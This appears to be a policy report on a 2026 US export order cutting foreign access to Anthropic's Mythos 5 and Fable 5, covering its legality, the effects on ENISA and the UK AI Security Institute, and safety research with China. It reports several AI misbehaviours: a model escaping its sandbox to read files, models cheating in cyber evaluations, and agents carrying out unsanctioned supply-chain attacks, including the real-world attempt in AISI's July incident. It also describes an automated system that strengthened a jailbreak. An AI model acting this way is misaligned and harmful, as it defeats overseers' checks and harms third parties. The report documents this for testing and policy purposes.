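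After months of negotiation, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which would have been the first European body to get it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the EU lost access days later. But according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, ENISA did not yet have active access in early June, and the EU still had to set up security safeguards first. The order therefore seems to have blocked an agreed plan before ENISA could begin work.

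The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed why the EU should depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission also opened talks with the White House. Anthropic had been willing to provide the model, but its consent was no longer enough.

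IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* does not present the shutdown as a warning to Europe in particular, noting that Americans lost the models just as completely as the French or the Japanese. However, the order named only foreigners, and Americans were the first to regain access to one of the models.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

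This first exception to the order depended on a person's employer. A Chinese citizen who worked for a listed American bank could use Mythos 5 without a license, but a British citizen who tested models for AISI could not. An employer is easy to verify, and a listed company has reason to supervise its staff. The same reasoning would have supported listing AISI, a known government body that had already worked with the model's developer.

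The second letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but needed a license for the version with more safeguards. The table shows what the three letters required, but not Anthropic's shutdown, which kept many people from using models they could lawfully use.

| User | June 12 to 25 | June 26 to 29 | After the June 30 letter |
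|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen in the United States | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | License needed for both models | License needed for Fable 5 only | No license needed |
| Foreign employee of a listed US organization | License needed for both models | License needed for Fable 5 only | No license needed |
| AISI | License needed for both models | License needed for both models | No license needed |

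On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks they "now" presented. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

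Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government at the same time:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
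- It will work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes promises of this kind as conditions of Fable 5's return. Nobody has published an agreement specifying what would happen if Anthropic broke a promise. None of the four promises protects a foreign tester's access if the department issues another order.

Some users who had lost Mythos 5 did not get it back immediately after the order was withdrawn. Techzine reports that the model stayed limited to approved American organizations while Anthropic coordinated with the government on adding foreign partners, even though no license was now necessary. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only and without the newer Mythos 5.1. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, but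 the order was in force for only 18 days of that time. The EU and Anthropic were also still negotiating what ENISA could do with the model. Anthropic may also have been cautious because the department had just shown that it could cut off foreign users overnight.

### Whether using a model is an export

According to Mayer Brown, the June 12 letter relied on two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Both apply to exports, so the government first had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

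Model weights are the easiest case, since access to them is probably a release of technology. But the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so this theory could justify restricting some of the company's staff but not its customers.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat a model's answers as the export, since an answer might contain controlled technology, such as information needed to develop certain tools for cyberattacks. Because the user clearly receives the answer, this approach avoids any argument about whether Anthropic released it. The Harvard Law Review replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. Most answers, such as a translated recipe, are unrelated to any controlled item.

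The last and broadest theory is that using the model is itself an export. BIS's past opinions on cloud services mostly weigh against this. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company supplying computing capacity sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the company did not have to ask about customers' nationality, the check that Anthropic could not perform in June 2026. In 2011 BIS said that a foreign employee could maintain a cloud provider's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' content, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

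The third opinion is more favorable to the government. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found no export of software when a foreigner runs a program on an American server, but said there "may be export of technology". BIS was describing customers who send in their own data and get it back processed, whereas a language model can give users technical information they never had. The government could fairly argue that its old opinions did not consider such a service.

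The Harvard Law Review finds two further obstacles in BIS's own rules. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to ignore that risk but treat every conversation with a model as a release because a rival might train its own system on millions of answers.

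Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act. If BIS could already control remote access, the House would have had little reason to pass a bill granting that power. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacked the power, though legislatures sometimes pass laws just to settle a doubt.

Even if access is an export, the military-intelligence ground is a weak basis for a worldwide order. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license even for a teacher in Norway. The government could answer that a Chinese or Russian officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That argument is serious when anyone can sign up for the product, but it is much weaker for AISI, because Anthropic knew exactly whom it was dealing with.

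### The lawsuit and the official defense

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. The company had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm from the order "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Anthropic did not join the suit.

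According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that the Berman Amendment protected Fable 5 and its answers as informational materials. The amendment limits only IEEPA, so that argument would have mattered mainly if the government had resorted to its sanctions powers under that law.

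Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. The dismissal left the order's legality undecided, so the department can use the same legal theory again. A future plaintiff may also end up without a ruling, because a short order can cause harm and end before a court decides.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through interagency review and that Kessler said none was required.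 The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

Officials can act faster without that review, which matters if a model is exposing dangerous abilities. But they may miss problems that another department would have raised. The State Department, for instance, could have warned that the order would cut off a British government tester.

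Kessler's answer may also be incomplete. In a June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (US House of Representatives, 2026), four House members from both parties had asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler described the procedure for is-informed letters, but the June order also relied on the power over emerging technologies, and a court might have held the department to both sets of rules.

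Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order under which developers may voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

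In an August letter, five members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration to publish its standards for restricting a model and to give companies a way to present evidence and appeal. They also asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who pose no security risk. The senators wanted an answer within 30 days and warned that customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones.

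## Foreign government testers and access before release

The June export order stopped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the middle of an evaluation. In September 2026 AISI missed testing a new Anthropic model altogether, although no export control prevented it by then. AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share anything. An exception to the export rules can therefore remove one obstacle to testing and leave others in place.

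### What a tester needs

Testing after launch can still uncover problems, but testing before release gives the developer time to fix them before attackers have the model. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also received versions the public never saw and internal information about the safeguards.

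Testers also need a version with the safeguards switched off. For example, when Fable 5's safety classifiers detect a request about hacking, they pass it to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic reported in its system card, a published account of the model's tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scores far higher at skills such as writing exploits. A tester with only the public version would have measured Opus 4.8 and learned little about what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers.

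Developers also have to help with the practical work, for example by explaining how a safeguard works and supplying enough computing power for a realistic test. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limits on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared and how hard a task they could solve. A tester with too little computing power may therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is.

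Finally, testers must be free to share what they find. In April 2026, two British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that once took rare expertise. According to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, they cited AISI's finding that an early version of Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model. If AISI had been allowed to tell only Anthropic, the ministers would have had much less to base their warning on.

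Nobody has turned these needs into a standard. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Without a definition, a company can give a tester a few days with the public version of its model and describe that as appropriate access.

### How export rules treat each kind of access

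The table shows how the American export rules apply to AISI when BIS has not sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

| What AISI receives | Status under the EAR | Does the developer need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Disputed: BIS's older opinions mostly suggest it is not an export, but the June order treated it as one | No |
| Unpublished technical data, such as a safeguard's design or source code | An export if it goes to London, and a deemed export if a British tester sees it in California | Usually not, because most unlisted technology can go to Britain without one |
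| Model weights | An export if the developer sends a copy; opening the files is probably a release of technology | No, since BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Controlled hacking tools for cyber tests | An export, but License Exception ACE generally covers governments of friendly countries | No |

Switching off the model's safeguards makes the first row harder to apply, because the model's answers are then more likely to contain controlled technology. If the answers themselves count as exports, some might need a license even when ordinary use does not.

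AISI's own findings are British work, but any unpublished technical data it copies from a developer into a report stays subject to the EAR. Sending that data on to Canada would be a reexport, though it would seldom need a license if the technology is unlisted.

AISI can therefore usually do its work without anyone applying to BIS for a license. But a single is-informed letter from BIS can quickly change every answer in the right-hand column, as AISI learned in June.

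### Testing before June, and the executive order

A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister was defending the government's record, but Anthropic has also said that AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave American agencies a claim to go first. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework with three parts:

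- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this, using a classified process that measures the model's cyber abilities.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

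The order does not mention foreign governments, and a water company fits the stated purpose of the partnerships better than AISI, the British testing body. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it would get access after the American agencies. For example, if a developer showed those agencies a model on May 1 and launched it on May 31, AISI would get the model on May 31, along with everyone else. AISI could test before release only if the developer delayed the launch or shared the model with AISI while the American agencies had access, which the order does not forbid.

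Foreign testers also cannot see the threshold that decides whether a model is covered. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. But RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator. AISI has no power to punish a company, which may be one reason companies have given it more access.

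The framework is voluntary, and the order bars using that section to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Refusal seemed less likely ten days later, when the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to a copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

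### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described it as the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Anthropic said in its launch post that the model was available only to a set of US organizations while the company worked with the US government to add others. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that AISI did not have the model.

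Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that an external partner tested the model and saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The model therefore still had some independent testing, though it lost the scrutiny of one experienced team. AISI was also still testing other companies' models. It examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, according to Jones.

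On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the government made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and because the companies were American. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

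No one has published the request, so its exact terms are unknown. It appears to have had no legal force, and nothing suggests that BIS required a license. The problem in September was therefore different from the one in June. A license exception naming AISI would have made clear that Anthropic could lawfully share Mythos 5.1, which the company had little reason to doubt. It would not have removed the risk of displeasing a government that had shut down the company's models three months earlier.

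On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters repeated the story but got no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the Mythos 5.1 gap because the reports trace back to one newspaper.

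Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, but it was probably longer. Butcher writes that the White House request prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have made the request by September 1, at least 40 days before the reported reversal. Neither Butcher nor Reuters reported whether Anthropic then gave AISI the model.

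### The letter to Andy Burnham

On November 29, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the letter on GOV.UK the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this view highly uncertain. They also wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. According to the summary of the letter in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), current safety methods have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

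Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee and set out four principles for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. One of the principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

If AI is speeding up its own development, a delay of 30 or 40 days sets a tester back more than it used to. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. At that pace, a tester who starts six weeks late loses about half the time before the next model arrives.

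### What AISI has found

The best evidence that AISI finds problems developers miss is in a paper from Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes blind spots that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in the company's safeguards. The testers also built a system that automatically improves its own attacks, and it turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic used the results to improve its filters. Although the company has some interest in praising government partners, it has less interest in publicizing that they broke its defenses.

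AISI's published work includes other results that a company might not look for or might not publish:

- In July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score that a model earned by cheating can mislead anyone who relies on it.
- In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that other people depend on.
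- It estimated that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The last result matters for export policy because it suggests roughly how much delay a control on closed models can create. AISI could measure the gap only because it had access to both kinds of model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers would have found anyway. Outside testing also misses some vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within days of its launch, after AISI and others had examined its safeguards.

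### The case for making foreign testers wait

AISI's own record is a good reason for caution. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI explained in its *Incident Report* that it had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. It later analyzed why Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack. AISI disclosed the incident itself and has since tightened its security, though it said in October that work remained. A developer could reasonably want stricter isolation before lending AISI a stronger model. The American official quoted by Politico did not give this as a reason for the September request.

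The risk of theft is a weaker objection to AISI's access when it uses a model over the internet, because the weights stay with the developer. Denying AISI access would not make those weights safe either. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. The American review has risks too. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

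A second team may also repeat work that the first has done. Suppose, for illustration, that American testers catch 60 percent of serious flaws in a model and AISI, working separately, also catches 60 percent. If their successes are independent, together they catch 84 percent, since each flaw has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent chance of escaping both. If AISI only repeats the American tests, the total stays at 60 percent and the developer's engineers have supported the same tests twice. The real benefit probably lies between these two cases, and the teams can increase it by dividing the work. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

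The US has the strongest case for testing first when a model is good at hacking. Testers may discover unknown flaws in software that US agencies use, and officials will want to repair them before anyone else learns of them. This justifies a head start, and perhaps a rule that testers report any flaw at once. It does not obviously justify keeping AISI out until launch, since British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software and need time to repair it too.

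The official's other reason, that the companies are American, concerns ownership more than security. Other governments could make the same argument. China could insist on testing Chinese models before any foreigner sees them, and American testers would have no principled grounds to object. RUSI expects American restrictions to push other countries toward open-weight models and systems of their own, which would leave Washington with less influence over who tests which models.

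### Partnerships between institutes

Similar institutes now exist in ten other countries, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. In 2025 a joint international exercise tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Other national institutes and some American evaluators have adopted Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

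Common methods let one institute check or build on another's results, but they do not give any institute access to a model. Britain's agreement with the United States, signed in April 2024, also included sharing access to models and exchanging staff, but it did not prevent the June cutoff or the September request.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on October 13, 2026, two days after the reported American reversal. They agreed to share more information on the most advanced models. Where appropriate, they will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

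If only one of the two institutes gets a model, the partnership could let the other learn from the results. But the developer's confidentiality terms may forbid this, and a White House request that covers one ally could easily cover both. AISI also signed or deepened agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026. None of these partners has much power over American developers.

### Ways to secure access

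The two interruptions of 2026 can be used to test any proposed solution, because a legal order caused one and a request caused the other.

| Way of securing access | Against an order like June's | Against a request like September's | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding with the developer | No help | No help | Either government pressure or a change of mind can end it |
| Agreement between governments | Helps only if American officials write it into the order or the export rules | The most help, because officials would have to break a promise to an ally | Officials may ignore or reinterpret it |
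| Authorization naming AISI in the export rules | The most help, if later orders leave it in force | Little help, because no license was missing | It permits sharing but obliges nobody to share |
| Testing at the developer's or a US agency's premises | No help by itself, because the order covered foreigners in the United States | Some help, because it answers concerns about security | The host can watch and limit the tests |

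The informal understanding between AISI and Anthropic let AISI begin testing without waiting for a treaty or a rule, and it worked well for almost three years. It failed in September for reasons outside the relationship, since both apparently wanted to keep working together.

The June 26 list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 is a recent precedent for a named authorization. BIS could write such a permission in advance, but it would need to draft the terms carefully. Even with a well-drafted permission, the developer could still refuse to provide access.

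Testing on someone else's premises gives the model's owner more control, but export law still applies, because the deemed-export rule also covers a British tester in San Francisco. AISI might also hesitate to use a company's computers for tests based on British intelligence, because the company could record the tests and later train a model to pass them. If a US agency were the host, AISI would depend on the government whose request led to its exclusion in September.

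An agreement between governments could address that request by letting both sides test at the same time, or by fixing a short American head start and guaranteeing AISI a minimum period before launch. With a ten-day head start in a 30-day window, AISI would still have 20 days. Combined with a named authorization, such an agreement would cover both of the ways AISI lost access in 2026.

Britain could instead pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them there. This would give AISI the power to require testing, which it now lacks, but the law might also require an American developer to share a model that the US government has ordered it not to share. The developer could comply with both governments by not releasing the model in Britain.

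## Safety research with scientists in rival countries

Britain's testers lost access to American models twice in 2026 even though Britain is an ally. Chinese researchers face a harder problem because China is the main target of the controls. An exception for them would have to cover knowledge that makes everyone safer but not knowledge that strengthens a rival.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and ask which parts of AI safety research rivals could share in a similar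 way.

### What cooperation could give away

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

1. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
2. It could help a rival catch up.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could let a participant do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

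They apply these criteria to four areas of research, and judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Verification seldom teaches anyone how to build a better system, but inspectors in a data center might learn about its security, and a country that helped design a verification method might hide a flaw in it to fake compliance later. The paper suggests developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

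Protocols are agreed procedures, including standards for reporting incidents. They mostly record what all sides already know, so the main danger is that governments and companies may push for standards that favor their own interests.

Sharing a computing cluster is much riskier than sharing software for running tests, such as AISI's Inspect, because a cluster built for safety experiments can also run harmful ones.

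The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they measure. A test for biased answers reveals little that is sensitive, but a test of hacking ability may require elicitation techniques (ways of getting a model to perform at its best), which a rival could use to improve its own model. Anyone trying to build a dangerous ability could also use a precise score for it to track their progress.

These verdicts are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the paper does not weigh the specific benefits of each kind of cooperation. It also does not assess interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, or alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. It warns that some safety techniques also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The table applies the same criteria to six kinds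 of safety work, including interpretability and alignment training.

| Kind of work | What sharing could give away | How far sharing could reasonably go |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Details of chips and data centers | Widely, if the methods are developed in the open |
| Evaluation standards | Little, if they stay general | Widely |
| Incident reports | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Widely after a fix; before that, to people who can act on them |
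| Interpretability | Insights that may help improve a model, and the weights if the model is closed | Widely for work on open-weight models |
| Alignment training | Methods that may also make a model more capable | Case by case |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Elicitation techniques and a target to aim for | General methods and some results, but seldom the tests themselves |

The amount of detail shared can matter as much as the topic. For example, two countries could agree that every developer should test for hacking ability without showing each other any of their tests.

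### Proposals and talks in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, lists verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation could benefit everyone. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this list, although they considered evaluations one of the harder areas.

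*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further, proposing joint red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model under controlled conditions, and joint risk evaluations of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure evaluations would be difficult for the United States and China because each would have to tell the other a good deal about its own power grid or networks.

Even verification research carries some risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research like its own could guide people trying to evade such restrictions.

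The two governments have begun with less risky subjects. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

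These talks have not loosened the export controls. At their meeting in Shenzhen that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that military decisions using AI should always involve humans, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on chips and remote computing the same week.

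### Papers and open-weight models

Much safety research can already cross the border without a license. Published papers are outside the EAR, and model weights that anyone may download generally are too. Researchers in both countries use this freedom. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* found that 106 Chinese papers at the conference featured Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta.

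Open weights allow research that remote access to a model does not, and the developer cannot withdraw them later. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its work.

How much such research reveals about the most advanced closed models depends partly on how far behind the open ones are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how the institute estimated a gap of four to seven months. The institute gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

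AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try every method of improving their scores.

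A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model four months ahead of an open one could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead, about 2.8 times as long. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded the trend. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

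A Chinese safety group can therefore use open models to study how a capable model plans an attack, or to test whether a method for detecting deception works. It cannot observe abilities that only the newest closed models have, or assume that a closed model trained differently will behave like an open one. AISI measured only hacking ability, so the gap for deception or biology could be larger or smaller.

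Researchers can learn even less about the safeguards around closed models by studying open ones. A developer that controls access can screen requests and ban users, but nobody can enforce these measures on a downloaded copy. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Researchers who tested GLM-5.2 would learn little about how well Claude's filters work.

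The leading open model in AISI's tests was Chinese, so an American exception for open weights would add little to what Chinese researchers can already use. Researchers outside China could lose more access, because China's draft export rules would require licenses, though automatic ones, for future open releases.

### Company bans on Chinese-owned customers

Company policy, as well as export law, may prevent a Chinese researcher from using an American model. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies and organizations, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. Anthropic said some groups were getting around its existing restrictions through subsidiaries abroad, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI's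 products were also unavailable in China.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic gave two main reasons for the ban. The first is that governments could legally compel these companies to share data with intelligence agencies. The second is that the companies might use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to speed up their own AI development.

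No one appears to have measured the 2025 ban's effect on researchers. A laboratory at a Chinese university had already lost official access because of its location. The ban would probably matter more to a safety team in Singapore that works for a Chinese technology company. A Chinese citizen at a British university should still have access, since the ban depends on who owns the organization, not on the user's nationality.

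Anthropic gave its own security reasons for its decision, unlike a bank that overcomplies because it fears a fine. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly advocated technology sanctions on China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models. A license exception or safe harbor would not remove any of these reasons, so a Chinese safety team could have BIS's permission and still not get an account.

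### Has tension reduced joint research?

The evidence that political tension has reduced cooperation is fairly strong for technology research in general but mixed for AI.

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, covers more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies. It found that joint work by American and Chinese scientists peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but just over a quarter by 2024.

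ASPI also calculates how intensely two countries collaborate:

intensity = joint output ÷ √(output of country A × output of country B)

This measure can fall even if no partnership ends. Suppose two countries produce 1,000 and 4,000 papers, 100 of them jointly. The intensity is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5 percent. If the second country's output grows to 16,000 and nothing else changes, the intensity drops to 2.5 percent. China's share of the research ASPI tracks grew from 13 percent in 2005 to nearly 40 percent. That growth would explain part of the decline in intensity, but it cannot explain the fall in the volume of joint work since 2019.

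ASPI links the turning point to American security policies, especially the China Initiative. This Justice Department program against economic espionage mainly prosecuted academics for not disclosing ties to Chinese institutions. But the pandemic also disrupted research and travel from 2020, so the timing alone does not prove that these policies caused the fall.

In a study of 1.4 million AI publications, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe international collaboration peaking from 2017 to 2021, then splitting into American and Chinese camps from 2022 to 2025. Other counts conflict for 2021. A Stanford report found that joint US-China AI papers fell to about 9,660 that year, from more than 10,000 in 2020 (Feng, *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*). But ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found a rise of about 3 percent.

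Collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories at NeurIPS has changed little since 2024. Knight counted 134 joint papers out of 4,497 that year and 141 out of 5,290 more recently, so the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

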